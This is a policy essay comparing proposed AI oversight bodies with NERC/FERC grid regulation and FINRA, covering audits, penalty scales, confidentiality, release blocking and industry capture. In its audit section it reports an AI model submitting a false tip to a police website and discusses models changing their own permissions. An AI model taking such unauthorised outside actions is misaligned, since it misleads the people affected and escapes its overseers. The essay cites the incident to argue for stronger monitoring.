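Auditors can learn more about conduct inside a company from logs and interviews than from tests. Interviews could have been valuable at OpenAI, where staff concerns about security reportedly went unheeded months before the Hugging Face breach. A confidential complaint line like the grid's would let employees raise such concerns between audits.

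Logs are harder to use because models now do so much work. Suppose that one session in 10,000 includes an improper action. An auditor who reads 1,000 sessions at random has less than a 10% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to read about 30,000. The auditor would work more efficiently by starting with sessions in which a model reached an outside website, changed its own permissions or met a restriction, and then reading a smaller random sample to see what this selection misses. Auditors will probably need AI to screen the logs, preferably not a model from the company under audit.

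The grid's nine months' notice is too long for AI audits. Some major models are released less than nine months apart, so a developer could prepare one model for inspection while already using the next. Permanent access, which Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to outside evaluators, would work better. The evidence locker is worth copying, but auditors should examine model weights where the developer stores them, because sending an auditor copies would create another place to steal them from.

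### What auditors can see so far

The auditors due under the Joint Commitment have the narrower task of checking only whether a company's controls work as the company intends. The White House's list of deadlines, which Stan reproduces, doesn't specify which records, models or employees they may see. An auditor who sees only written policies and selected test results could, in good faith, approve a company whose staff ignore both. The auditors' contracts will therefore matter more than the hiring date, especially any terms on access to raw logs and on what happens if the company refuses a request.

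California's law, SB 53, gives the government a larger role. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while giving public bodies power to verify the companies' claims. The report argues that this can produce evidence for better rules later. But it concludes that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and assess companies, and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

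A small incident shows how much depends on developers detecting problems themselves. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic described this and other unintended actions on October 9, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

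The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But the police could hardly have reported the incident themselves, since a false tip from a model looks much like one from a person. By contrast, when a large power plant suddenly disconnects, instruments across the region record it, whether or not the owner reports it. An AI regulator would have fewer outside signals like these, so it would have to rely more on companies' reports than NERC does.

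A reporting deadline would address only part of the delay. If it runs from the date a company discovers an incident, a company that seldom reads its logs can take months to discover one and still report on time. The rule should therefore also set a deadline, perhaps a week, for reviewing what models send to outside websites. An auditor could identify the improper messages in a month of that traffic and compare the date of each with the date the company first noticed it.

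## Penalties and other sanctions

Once a Regional Entity confirms a violation, its staff must decide whether to fine the company. The law allows fines of more than $1.5 million a day for each violation, but most violations do not result in a fine.

### How NERC sets a penalty

Under section 215, a penalty must "bear a reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation" and take into account the company's efforts to fix the problem promptly. NERC's sanction guidelines explain how staff use these criteria to set the amount.

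Staff start with two ratings, a risk factor and a severity level. NERC assigns each requirement a risk factor in advance, based on how much harm a violation could do to the grid. The severity level measures how far the company fell short. A utility that failed to train five of its hundred operators would get a lower severity level than one that trained nobody. NERC's original table gave a penalty range for each combination of the two ratings, per violation and per day.

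| Risk factor of the requirement | Lower severity | Moderate severity | High severity | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | $1,000–$3,000 | $2,000–$7,500 | $3,000–$15,000 | $5,000–$25,000 |
| Medium | $2,000–$30,000 | $4,000–$100,000 | $6,000–$200,000 | $10,000–$335,000 |
| High | $4,000–$125,000 | $8,000–$300,000 | $12,000–$625,000 | $20,000–$1,000,000 |

These ranges leave staff a lot of discretion. In the bottom right corner, the highest fine is 50 times the lowest.

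Staff then raise the amount if the company hid the violation, broke the rule on purpose or had done the same thing before, and lower it if the company reported itself, cooperated or had a good compliance program. They also consider whether the company can afford the fine and whether it profited from the violation. A company's record counts against it mainly when an earlier violation had a similar cause. That applied to less than 16% of the moderate and serious violations filed in the five years to mid-2025, according to NERC.

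The legal maximum is higher than the top of the original table. FERC raised it in January 2025 from $1,544,521 to $1,584,648 per violation per day, according to its Federal Register notice. The maximum normally rises with inflation every year, but the White House budget office canceled the 2026 increase because a lapse in government funding had left no consumer price figures for October 2025 (OMB, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*). In August 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment* still gave the 2025 figure. NERC periodically raises its own upper limit to follow FERC's.

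### From the Regional Entity to FERC

The Regional Entity sends the company a notice describing the alleged violation and proposing a penalty. According to FERC's *Guidance Order on Reliability Notices of Penalty* (2008), the company can accept both, negotiate a settlement, or contest the case, which may lead to a hearing. The Regional Entity then sends the penalty and the evidence to a committee of NERC's board for review.

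If NERC agrees, it files a notice of penalty with FERC, and the 30-day review period begins. In 2008 FERC said that in deciding whether to review a penalty, it would look at how serious the violation was, what harm it caused or risked, whether NERC had treated similar cases alike, and whether the penalty would improve compliance.

FERC originally planned to receive settlements for information only, but in 2008 it began examining them like any other penalty. Because companies settle nearly every case, this let FERC review almost all of NERC's enforcement. It also created a lot of paperwork. According to First and Faugust, the file for a single minimal-risk violation with no penalty would include a settlement agreement, a second document restating its terms, the original self-report or audit report, a repair plan, and certificates that the company had carried out the plan.

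Companies and inspectors reported more than 1,200 violations in 2008, and the Regional Entities soon fell behind. Staff documenting old paperwork errors had less time for current dangers, and companies waited months to learn what they owed.

### Lighter tracks for minor violations

In October 2009 NERC asked FERC to approve 564 penalties against 140 companies in one filing. All the violations were older and relatively minor. FERC accepted the filing and told NERC that the size of each record should match the importance of the violation, suggesting something like parking and speeding tickets.

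NERC's first ticket system, introduced in early 2011, lasted about seven months. Tickets were available only for violations of requirements that NERC had rated lower or medium risk in advance, which excluded too many trivial cases. A company can break an important rule harmlessly, for instance by signing a vital inspection record a day late. The methods that lasted depend instead on the risk posed by the particular violation, which staff rate as minimal, moderate or serious.

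| Track | Which violations | Does the company pay? | FERC's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full notice of penalty | Serious or complicated ones | Usually | 30-day period for review |
| Spreadsheet notice of penalty (from 2011) | Simpler ones that still call for a penalty | Usually, but less | 30-day period for review |
| Find, fix, track and report (proposed 2011, accepted 2012) | Minimal risk; some moderate risk since 2013 | No | Examines a sample with NERC |
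| Compliance exception (from 2015) | Minimal risk only | No | Examines a sample with NERC |

The last two tracks still require the company to repair the fault. For find-fix-track cases, FERC also required a senior officer to attest to the repair, and in 2013 it refused NERC's request to drop that requirement. Signing is almost no burden if the company has made the repair, and it gives the officer a personal reason to check.

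FERC has set limits on leniency. In 2015 it rejected NERC's plan to keep compliance exceptions private, and it made Regional Entities reconsider lenient treatment when a company repeats a violation. In 2017 it refused to extend compliance exceptions to moderate-risk violations. In 2022 it rejected a plan to replace monthly submissions of compliance exceptions with periodic samples, because it would no longer have seen much of NERC's enforcement.

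An AI body would also need simpler procedures for minor lapses, even with only a dozen members. A developer that runs millions of model sessions a day could log thousands of small lapses, and preparing a full case file for each would overwhelm the inspectors. It would be important to copy the grid's condition that every lapse stays on the record, so that inspectors can see when several small ones share a cause.

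NERC's latest idea would be harder to apply to AI. In 2024 it proposed a period after some new standards take effect in which companies could discuss their difficulties without fear of penalties. Grid standards stay in force for years, so a few lenient months make little difference. If an AI body replaced its tests every four months and gave developers three months' grace each time, it could enforce the tests for only a quarter of the year.

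### What companies have paid

Of the 564 penalties in the 2009 filing, 541 were for zero dollars. The other 23 totaled $91,000, an average of about $4,000. Today the Regional Entities close most cases without a fine. More than 90% of the violations they processed in the first half of 2025 posed only a minimal risk and were eligible for compliance exceptions, which carry no fine, so companies probably paid nothing for around nine in ten.

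Ordinary fines are far below the legal maximum. Orange and Rockland's $102,000 fine for misjudging the capacity of 17 facilities works out to $6,000 per facility. At the maximum rate, one violation would reach that amount in about an hour and a half. *FERC Upholds $150K Penalty for Facility Misratings* (Mann, 2025) reports that in January 2025 FERC let stand a $150,000 penalty for similar errors, and that the penalty came from a monthly spreadsheet listing 22 violations of the ratings standards.

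FERC's own investigators took part in the largest cases, most of which followed blackouts. In October 2009 Florida Power & Light agreed to a $25 million settlement over a 2008 blackout in southern Florida. It paid $10 million to the US Treasury and $10 million to NERC, and had to spend the other $5 million on reliability improvements. After the September 2011 blackout in the Southwest, the Imperial Irrigation District in California settled for $12 million, $9 million of which went into improving its own system. WECC had been coordinating the Western grid as well as enforcing the standards there. It and its successor as coordinator jointly settled for $16 million.

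In January 2019, NERC filed a $10 million settlement covering 127 violations of the CIP standards, the largest penalty to go through the ordinary chain up to that time. NERC individually rated 13 of the violations as serious, 62 as moderate and 52 as minimal, but concluded that together they posed a serious risk.

None of these sums was large for the company that paid it. Florida Power & Light's settlement was roughly 0.2% of its 2009 revenue of about $11 billion. But the settlements that required spending on repairs did more than their size suggests, because they paid for some of the equipment and staff whose absence had contributed to the blackout.

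Companies hardly ever contest penalties. First and Faugust write that the contested cases before NERC "can be counted on two hands". Of the 1,025 violations that NERC published in spreadsheet notices between 2011 and 2020, only 44 lacked a settlement. FERC has reviewed the facts of a penalty afresh only once, in 2015, when it upheld a fine of $52,000. It has examined a handful of other penalties in which the parties disputed only the law.

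Cost is probably part of the reason companies dispute so few penalties. A company facing a $52,000 fine can easily spend more than that on lawyers, and it will have to deal with the same regional staff for years afterward. Companies also bargain over penalties before FERC sees a case, and a company that has won a large reduction has no reason to appeal. The low number of disputes is therefore weak evidence of whether the penalties are right.

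An AI developer would have more reason than a utility to fight a ruling, because a ruling against one model could delay a product worth billions of dollars. Thomas also expects most disputes to settle, through a process aimed at fixing the problem. A developer that refused to settle could go through formal adjudication and then appeal to the SRO's board, the supervisor and a federal court. A contested grid penalty can go through much the same stages. Utilities seldom use them, but a dozen rich AI companies might use every one, so the SRO should budget for long cases from the start.

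### Violators without names

FERC generally wants enforcement cases to be public, but it has always allowed an exception for information that could endanger the grid's security. NERC applied this exception to violations of the CIP standards. For about ten years, it published the penalties but called each violator an "unidentified registered entity".

The penalized companies' names did not always stay secret. In 2018, a Freedom of Information Act request revealed that Pacific Gas and Electric had received a $2.7 million penalty after a contractor left records of more than 30,000 pieces of the utility's equipment exposed on the internet for 70 days. Reporters identified the company in the $10 million case as Duke Energy within days of the filing, although NERC did not confirm it. The penalty would have been about 0.04% of Duke's 2018 revenue of about $24 billion.

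In August 2019 the staffs of FERC and NERC proposed to publish each violator's name, the standard it broke and the size of the penalty, but keep the details secret. Many utilities objected, and in September 2020 the staffs decided instead to keep CIP penalty filings entirely confidential. Outsiders therefore can't calculate how much NERC fines the industry in a year, because most reported violations are of CIP standards.

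Supporters of secrecy argue that publishing a violator's name and the standard it violated helps attackers find weaknesses. A utility that was slow to install security patches last year may still be slow, and other parts of its network may have the same flaw. Companies may also be franker in their self-reports if they know the reports will stay private.

Critics reply that a company has usually fixed the fault by the time its penalty is final, so secrecy protects its reputation more than the grid. State regulators and investors can't press a utility about violations they have never heard of, and researchers can't check whether NERC treats large and small companies alike. Oddly, the present rule lets anyone look up a utility that made a trivial mistake in a maintenance schedule, but not one that broke the cybersecurity rules 127 times.

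There is a strong case for hiding technical details, but a weak one for hiding companies' names long after the repair. FERC refused to let NERC keep minor violations private because publication teaches other companies and helps outsiders oversee NERC, and the same reasoning counts against hiding names.

Anonymity would work even worse for AI. With a dozen members, readers would often guess the company from the date and the kind of model. Disclosing many AI violations, such as a skipped test or an incident reported three weeks late, also wouldn't help anyone steal a model. Disclosing a flaw in the protection of model weights could, which makes that kind of violation much closer to a CIP violation. An AI statute could require the body to publish the company's name, the rule and the penalty by a fixed date, perhaps 90 days after the repair, and let it withhold technical details for longer.

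### What the grid's maximum would cost an AI developer

Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July. Half of that, $50 billion, is a reasonable round figure for one leading developer. If such a company broke one rule for 30 days, the grid's maximum penalty would be about $47.5 million, or a little over eight hours of the company's revenue. The maximum for a full year would be about $578 million.

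The American AI laws allow much smaller fines than this, and the European law allows larger ones.

| Law | Maximum fine | As a share of $50 billion in revenue | Time to take in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid maximum, one violation for 30 days | $47.5 million | 0.1% | 8 hours |
| Grid maximum, one violation for a year | $578 million | 1.2% | 4 days |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.002% | 11 minutes |
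| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.002% to 0.006% | 11 to 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3%, or $1.5 billion | 11 days |

Revenue overstates what these companies can spare, because they spend so much on computing. A better comparison for the fine is what a developer gains by breaking the rule. Suppose a new model will bring in $10 billion a year and the developer releases it 30 days early by skipping the required tests. It collects about $820 million in those 30 days. Most of that money might have come anyway, a month later or from customers of its older models. But if only a tenth is a real gain, the developer is $82 million better off, so it would profit even if it were certain to be caught and fined $47.5 million.

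How the law counts violations matters more than the daily limit. If skipping ten tests counts as ten violations, the penalty for the same 30 days could reach $475 million, and the early release would no longer be profitable. At the maximum rate, the penalty for the 127 violations in the 2019 cyber case would have been about $6 billion for a single month. An AI statute that copied the grid's daily limit without a rule for counting violations would leave lawyers to argue over the number that most affects the penalty.

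FERC has also ordered very large payments outside reliability cases. On April 16, 2026, it ordered American Efficient and affiliated companies to pay $1.1 billion for alleged fraud in a market for generating capacity, according to the Troutman Energy Report. The total combines civil penalties with disgorgement, the surrender of profits made by breaking the rules. The Federal Power Act sets the same daily maximum penalty for market manipulation as for reliability violations, so the maximum alone can't explain why reliability fines are small.

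A more likely explanation is that fraud produces a gain that investigators can calculate, while a utility that forgets to update a server saves very little. Skipping a safety test to beat a rival would resemble fraud, because the developer would make money from the violation and its sales records would show roughly how much. A fine for AI developers should therefore start with that gain and add to it, because some violations will go undetected. If inspectors catch half of them, a fine of twice the gain only makes the developer break even on average.

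If an AI law required penalties to bear a "reasonable relation to the seriousness of the violation," a developer that released an untested model could argue that its violation was minor because nobody was hurt. NERC avoids this problem by rating the potential harm as well as the actual harm, and an AI statute should expressly require the same.

### Blocking a release

For a frontier developer, a delay can easily cost more than a fine. If a new model would bring in $10 billion a year, each week of delay postpones or loses about $190 million in sales, and the developer may also lose customers to a rival. Thomas would let the SRO order extra tests for a borderline model or stricter monitoring for a repeat offender. He calls these lighter sanctions and leaves suspensions and large fines to the supervising agency, but three weeks of extra testing could cost a developer more than any fine in the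 grid's history.

This makes the division of work less clear than it looks, because an SRO that can order more tests already has a strong sanction. A developer with influence over the SRO's staff could use that power to slow down a competitor. The rules should limit how long extra testing can last and require written reasons for ordering it. A mistaken block is also hard to undo, since an agency can refund a fine with interest but can't restore the weeks a developer lost while a competitor took its customers.

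The European Commission has a power of this kind. Under the AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. In the United States, the nearest example is from June 2026, when export controls kept two Anthropic models off the market for 19 days.

A block on public release has little effect on a company that wants the model mainly for its own research. The sanction would then have to restrict internal use, for example by barring the company from using the model to write code for the next model until it had completed the tests. Inspectors would need continuing access to the company's systems to check that it complied.

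### Contracts, expulsion and individuals

Losing federal contracts would hurt some developers far more than others, and it would hurt the agencies that use their models. An agency that depends on one developer's system will ask for an exemption, and officials who grant a few exemptions will find it hard to refuse the next. Suspending a company from new contracts while letting it finish existing ones would be easier to carry out.

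Expulsion works in finance because a broker can't do business with the public without belonging to FINRA. It would work for AI only if the law likewise barred nonmembers from releasing frontier models. A developer expelled from a voluntary body such as the planned SAFA would lose its influence over the standards but would no longer have to follow them, and some companies might prefer that.

Sanctions on individuals are easier to impose than sanctions on firms, because a ban ends a person's career without closing a company or cutting off its customers. Regulators also use them more. FINRA barred 187 people in 2025 but expelled only one firm. An AI body that licensed safety officers, as Thomas suggests, could revoke the license of an officer who signed a false statement.

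Taking away a safety officer's license could punish the wrong person. If a chief executive pressed the officer to approve a model, the penalty would fall on the weaker of the two and make the job harder to fill. Executives who approve a release should therefore sign as well, as senior officers do for grid repairs, and face the same ban for a false statement. Even then, a researcher barred in one country might find work in another.

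Publicizing violations requires no statutory authority, which is why NERC relied on it before 2005. It might put more pressure on an AI developer than on a utility, because the developer's customers can quickly switch to a competitor. But customers may not care about a violation that hasn't hurt them. For example, a report that a developer released a model without testing it for biological weapons risks could alarm governments without reducing sales.

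### Whether utilities are a special case

Grid penalties may have stayed low partly because a regulator can't close a utility, a constraint that applies less to AI developers. If NERC ordered the only transmission company in a region to stop operating, it would cause the kind of blackout its standards are meant to prevent. NERC's guidelines allow limits on a company's activities, but these are practical mainly for companies the grid can do without, such as a power trader or the owner of one small plant.

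Blocking the release of a new AI model is less disruptive than withdrawing one already in wide use, because customers can keep using the old model. Hospitals and software companies may have built their work around a model that is already in use. As more businesses do this, a leading developer will become harder to shut down, much as a utility is. That is a reason to apply the strongest sanctions before release, when nobody depends on the model yet.

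The other feature is that utilities may be able to pass their costs on to captive customers. Regulators usually let a utility include the costs of repairs and compliance staff in its rates, but state commissions generally make shareholders pay an investor-owned utility's fines. City utilities and cooperatives have no outside shareholders, so their customers ultimately pay the fines. Since 2008, FERC has also been willing to consider requests from nonprofit grid operators to pass penalties on to the companies that use their systems.

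An AI developer can raise its prices without anyone's permission, but it has competitors. If the body fined only one developer, that developer would lose business by raising prices to cover the fine, so its investors would bear most of the cost. A fine equal to the same share of revenue should therefore hurt an AI developer more than a cooperative utility. The fines that California's and New York's laws now allow are too small for this to make much difference.

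## Industry influence over the rules and the regulator

The companies that could face NERC's penalties also vote on its standards and help choose its board. Critics of self-regulation say that members in arrangements like this will write weak rules to save themselves trouble or, conversely, expensive rules that they can afford but newcomers can't.

A rule can burden small companies more than large ones and still fail to improve safety. Suppose AI developers had to file thousands of pages of safety documents every year, and nobody had to act on them. If the paperwork cost each developer $20 million, it would take 0.04% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $200 million, without making either company's models safer. Investigators of the 2003 blackout complained that NERC's standards were "frequently administrative and technical rather than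 results-oriented".

The remedies differ, though. A supervisor that can order tougher rules, as FERC can, is a good defense against weak rules, but it could raise the barriers to newcomers.

### The critique of NERC

Macey and colleagues argue that two of the three conditions that once justified self-regulation by NERC no longer hold. The industry must have expertise that a government agency lacks. Companies must have reasons to police one another. And the industry's interests must match the public's, or someone must be able to hold it to account when they don't. They accept that NERC still has the expertise, though more in large conventional power plants than in rooftop solar or small batteries. They think the other two conditions have failed because utilities now compete with companies that sell wind, solar, storage and cuts in demand.

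In 2023 the body that votes on standards had 125 transmission owners, 117 generators and 105 utilities that serve retail customers, but only eight electricity users and three government bodies. A large utility can vote in all three of the biggest segments, and it often influences the regional grid operators and Regional Entities that vote in two more. An independent solar company usually votes in one. The authors conclude that the major utilities have "functional veto power". The same segments also elect the committee that manages the drafting of standards.

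A rough calculation supports a weaker version of this claim. If everyone registered in 2023 had voted, the three big segments would have carried about 39% of the weighted vote, because segments with fewer than ten voters count for less. A draft fails if more than a third of the weighted vote opposes it. Utilities would therefore have needed about 85% of the votes in those three segments to block a draft by themselves, and those segments also include independent companies. If utilities had also controlled the grid operators' and Regional Entities' votes, their potential share would have been 59%, and they could easily have blocked a draft.

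The paper describes four patterns as effects of this influence. The first is that NERC's reports favor power plants that run constantly and can store fuel on site. After the 2021 Texas blackout, NERC, FERC and the Regional Entities made 28 recommendations, almost all about conventional plants and their fuel.

The second pattern is in how NERC measures reliability. It normally sets a target of 15% spare capacity for regions that rely on conventional plants. This works well if plants fail one at a time, but more than half of Texas's generating capacity failed together in 2021. The target is a reference level in NERC's assessments, and states and grid operators often set their own, so it has less force than the paper's heading, "Reliability Standards Created for Baseload Resources", suggests.

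Third, utilities use NERC's rules to gain advantages elsewhere. In 2014 Wisconsin Electric asked NERC to certify Michigan's Upper Peninsula as a separate balancing area, a zone where one operator matches electricity supply to demand. NERC checked only whether the operator was technically competent. But closing one of the company's coal plants would have made the new area violate NERC's standards, so the company became entitled to payments for keeping two coal plants open. Other utilities accused it of drawing the boundary to shift costs onto them.

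Far more money is at stake in transmission. In PJM's region, a utility that needs a line to meet NERC's standards can build it outside the regional planning process and so avoid competing for the work. About two-thirds of transmission investment in the region has gone to local needs. The authors suspect that utilities prefer local lines because these keep competitors out, but admit they can't prove it.

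The fourth pattern is that Regional Entities help write NERC's assessments. They supply the data, choose how to forecast demand, and often draft the section on their own region. When NERC reported that the Southeast would have enough capacity, it relied on SERC, which the authors describe as consisting entirely of large utilities in that region. Industry reviewers and a NERC subcommittee check each submission, but only NERC's name appears on the result.

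These cases show that a neutral technical rule can be worth a lot of money to an established company, but not that NERC wrote any standard to hurt a competitor. The authors say they see no deliberate favoritism by NERC in the Michigan case. Part of their critique also judges NERC by how well it supports the move to clean energy, a duty Congress did not give it in section 215. A reader who cares only about reliability may be glad that NERC values plants with fuel on site, since pipelines can freeze. NERC's slow work on solar inverters is harder to excuse, because its own reports had identified the danger and FERC still had to order the standards.

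The milder proposed reforms would keep NERC in its present role. Public representatives, chosen by election or public appointment, would fill perhaps a third of the board. NERC would redraw the voting segments, and a committee of federal and state officials would review its work. The bolder proposals would let FERC's own staff draft the standards with NERC as an adviser, or give FERC control over transmission planning and power supply as well. These carry an acknowledged risk of more lawsuits and of making NERC less willing to share its expertise. Canadian provinces, where FERC has no authority, would also need new agreements.

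### Weak drafts and FERC's corrections

A 2012 case offers more direct evidence that industry votes produce weak rules. FERC sent back a planning standard that would have let companies plan to cut off customers after a single failure on the grid. It called the provision "vague, unenforceable" and unresponsive to earlier orders.

In March 2010 FERC lost patience and gave NERC six months to write a new standard for frequency response, the way the grid steadies itself when supply and demand drift apart. The same day, it ordered NERC to stop failed ballots from blocking FERC's directives. Critics called the day's orders the "March Massacre". At a conference that July, one industry representative said that a discussion among chief executives could settle 99% of the harder issues. Marc Spitzer, a FERC commissioner, asked whether some of the stalemates came from disagreements over policy rather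 than engineering. The question was fair, because a company can understand a technical problem and still not want to pay to fix it.

Cost also drove later disputes over exemptions from the cold-weather standards and from the ride-through standard for solar and wind plants. A more lenient ride-through standard would have helped these newer technologies, so weak rules don't always favor incumbents.

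First and Faugust, reliability lawyers at FERC, present this history as evidence that federal oversight works. FERC warned in 2006 that a standard must not reflect the "lowest common denominator" of industry practice. By 2025 it had sent back only three standards, because it usually approves a flawed standard and separately orders improvements. FERC also checks NERC's proposals to retire requirements. In a review that began in 2017, NERC proposed retiring 72, and FERC agreed to 70.

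The two articles disagree about how far FERC must defer to NERC. Macey and colleagues call the legal test "unusually stringent". According to First and Faugust, the duty to give NERC's expertise "due weight" creates no presumption in NERC's favor, and NERC must explain its technical reasoning before FERC has anything to weigh. FERC's conduct supports First and Faugust's reading, because its hundreds of directives would be hard to explain if it had to accept the industry's judgment.

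FERC did less well when it had no draft to correct. Macey and colleagues recount that after the outages of 2011, FERC repeatedly recommended a cold-weather standard, but NERC and the Regional Entities were reluctant to develop one. FERC had the power to order a standard, but it didn't do so.

### How NERC's safeguards have worked

NERC's main internal safeguard is a board of 12 trustees who are barred from working for the companies it regulates. Many have worked in the industry before, and in 2023 they included former utility executives, consultants and a former president of a Regional Entity. This experience helps them follow technical arguments, but it may also incline them to see problems as a utility would. The trustees can adopt or reject a draft standard, but they can't edit it. They can also bypass a failed ballot, but they first did so in 2024, after FERC set a deadline. Their independence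 had left them free to overrule the voters earlier, but they seldom had much reason to.

A committee of members representing 12 sectors elects the trustees. The sectors include different kinds of utility, independent generators, large and small customers, and governments. (Macey and colleagues give the number as ten, which is the number of segments that vote on standards.) No single sector can choose the board, but trustees who want another term still need support from the industry they oversee.

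Balanced voting has been a weaker protection against industry influence than the rules suggest. Customers can carry as much voting weight as transmission owners, but in 2023 only five large users and three small ones had registered. A hospital or a shopkeeper has little reason to pay an engineer to read draft standards. Paying for a few expert advocates for customers would probably limit industry influence more than giving customers extra votes.

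Requiring FERC to approve NERC's budget helps protect NERC from financial pressure by its members. But a well-funded organization can still write weak standards, and a budget review is a poor way to find them.

Finally, FERC reviews NERC's overall performance, first after three years and then every five. In the 2010 review, companies complained that FERC's many detailed instructions were undermining NERC's independence. FERC answered that independence means independence from the companies that must follow the standards. FERC was right, although this answer also suited its own interests. The reviews have been less useful for judging how well NERC does its job. In 2014 FERC said that future assessments could include regular measurements of performance. Ten years later it was still asking for them, and it ordered NERC to develop a full set of measures for its standards and enforcement work.

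FERC could in theory end NERC's certification after a bad review, and Macey and colleagues suggest using that threat to force reforms. But no other organization is ready to take over, so NERC could reasonably doubt that FERC would follow through. An AI supervisor would have the same difficulty, so it would need smaller sanctions, such as removing a director who refused to enforce the rules.

### FINRA's board and its critics

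According to Thomas, FINRA's board has 10 industry governors and 12 public governors. An industry governor must have a current or recent connection to a member firm, while a public governor cannot have a material business relationship with one. Some critics say many public governors nevertheless have close ties to finance.

The public governors have a narrow majority of twelve to ten. They can outvote a united industry only if all twelve agree. If one sides with the industry, the vote is tied at 11, and if two do, the industry wins. The narrow margin matters less when the firms disagree among themselves, as brokers of different sizes often do.

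Critics on the left think FINRA is too easy on its members. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favoring the brokerages that fund it over the investors it should protect. Brad Bennett, a former enforcement chief, said its fines are so low that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. SLCG, a consulting firm, found that FINRA had not used the label in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 firms qualified. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities cases, so it has an interest in finding bad brokers. A single year is also a short test of a new power.

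Critics on the right object to the organization's existence. In September 2025 the Washington Examiner published a case for abolishing bodies like FINRA, which it called an "administrative state inside the administrative state". These critics object that private officials use government power without having to answer to voters. Stricter fines would satisfy Warren but strengthen this objection. Publishing the reasons for decisions and allowing a quick appeal to the SEC would partly address both concerns.

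### Why AI is a harder case

FINRA has thousands of member firms, but an AI organization might start with a handful. Joseph Hoefer warns in the Washington Examiner that such a body could become "a cartel for the largest labs". Like Thomas, he would bar its members from deciding which companies it covers.

The members would also have financial ties to each other. Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI and has invested in Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in several of the developers that buy its chips. Google has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so two of the three founders of the planned standards authority, SAFA, would be Google and a company it partly owns. Google would lose money on its investment if a rule seriously damaged Anthropic, so it is not a neutral judge of such a rule. But its minority stake doesn't let it decide how Anthropic votes, and the two compete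 for customers.

Whether a company leads in AI doesn't fully predict whether it supports an AI regulator. Kahn reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed Hassabis's plan, and that Altman and Musk, both rivals of Google, called it thoughtful. Carmi Levy, a technology analyst, called it a "self-serving roadmap". 李 writes that Meta's Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Huang, who opposed the White House's version, had both questioned the need for new AI regulation. Both companies could easily afford to comply, so the expense is unlikely to be their main objection. Meta may fear rules written by its competitors, or it may want fewer rules.

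According to 李, part of the fear that SAFA will shut out competitors is that open-weight developers will have little say in writing its standards. A company that runs its own model can monitor how customers use it and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but a company can do neither once it has published its model's weights. A rule requiring both would therefore ban all new open-weight models, including harmless ones.

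A ban may be right for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but for a weak model it would mainly protect companies that sell access to closed models. The supervisor should ask what danger the ban reduces and whether open-weight developers could reduce it another way, such as by removing dangerous material from the training data. It should make that judgment itself, as FERC must when a grid standard affects competition.

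According to Thomas, companies that joined a voluntary version of the SRO could also set norms that would probably survive once Congress recognized it. He offers this lasting advantage as an incentive to join, but latecomers would fear it. On the grid, most of NERC's voluntary standards became law in 2007 after FERC reviewed them. An AI statute could make the voluntary rules expire after a year or two unless the full membership had a chance to comment and the supervisor approved them again.

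### Testing Thomas's remedies

| | Who sits on the board? | Who chooses them? |
|---|---|---|
| NERC | 12 trustees, none employed by a company it regulates | A committee representing 12 sectors |
| FINRA | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Firms elect some industry governors; the board appoints most of the others |
| Hassabis's plan | Independent experts, open-source representatives and presumably developers | Not specified |
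| Thomas's SRO | Independent governors, with two or three more seats than the industry | Members elect the industry governors; both groups must approve each independent |

Thomas regards the board as perhaps the most important design choice, and an independent majority as a main defense against capture. But if independent members outnumber industry members by only two or three, the board has the same weakness as FINRA's. A united industry would need only two independent votes to win, whatever the size of the board. AI developers would often disagree, because a rule that hurts one usually helps another. They would be most united when a rule cost all of them money, as a safety rule easily could.

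His method of choosing independent governors would also give the industry a veto, because each candidate would need a majority of the industry governors as well as a majority of the sitting independents. The aim is to find people the industry respects, but the industry could use the veto to reject anyone with a record of criticizing it. It could even gain by keeping seats empty, since two independent vacancies on a board of 12 independents and 10 industry governors would leave the sides equal. Congress could prevent this by letting independents stay until their successors take over. An even simpler solution would be to copy NERC and keep company employees off the board, which they could still advise through technical committees.

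Electing the industry governors has clearer benefits. Thomas prefers it to giving every company a seat because an elected governor needs support from several companies and can't act only for one. But the voting method matters. If 12 members filled five seats and each could cast one vote per seat, any seven that agreed could win all five, and open-weight developers and startups might never win a seat. If members could put all five votes on one candidate, any three that cooperated could be sure of a seat. FINRA handles the problem by reserving seats for small firms.

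Thomas's levy on computing is the most convincing of his remedies, because no developer could threaten to stop paying. He would have the statute set a minimum and maximum levy as a share of spending on computing. The minimum would stop a supervisor friendly to the industry from quietly shrinking the SRO's budget. The levy would have to cover computing that companies supply to themselves, or Google and Meta would pay much less than a startup that rents all its chips.

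None of these remedies fully deals with people moving between AI developers and the bodies that oversee them. Most people who know how to test a frontier model learned to do it at a company that builds them. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, both listed as possible advisers to SAFA, once worked at OpenAI. If Christiano advised SAFA while keeping his present roles at OpenAI's foundation and CAISI, he would have ties to a developer, the industry body and the government's testers at the same time. Excluding everyone who has worked at a developer would leave SAFA without many of the best evaluators.

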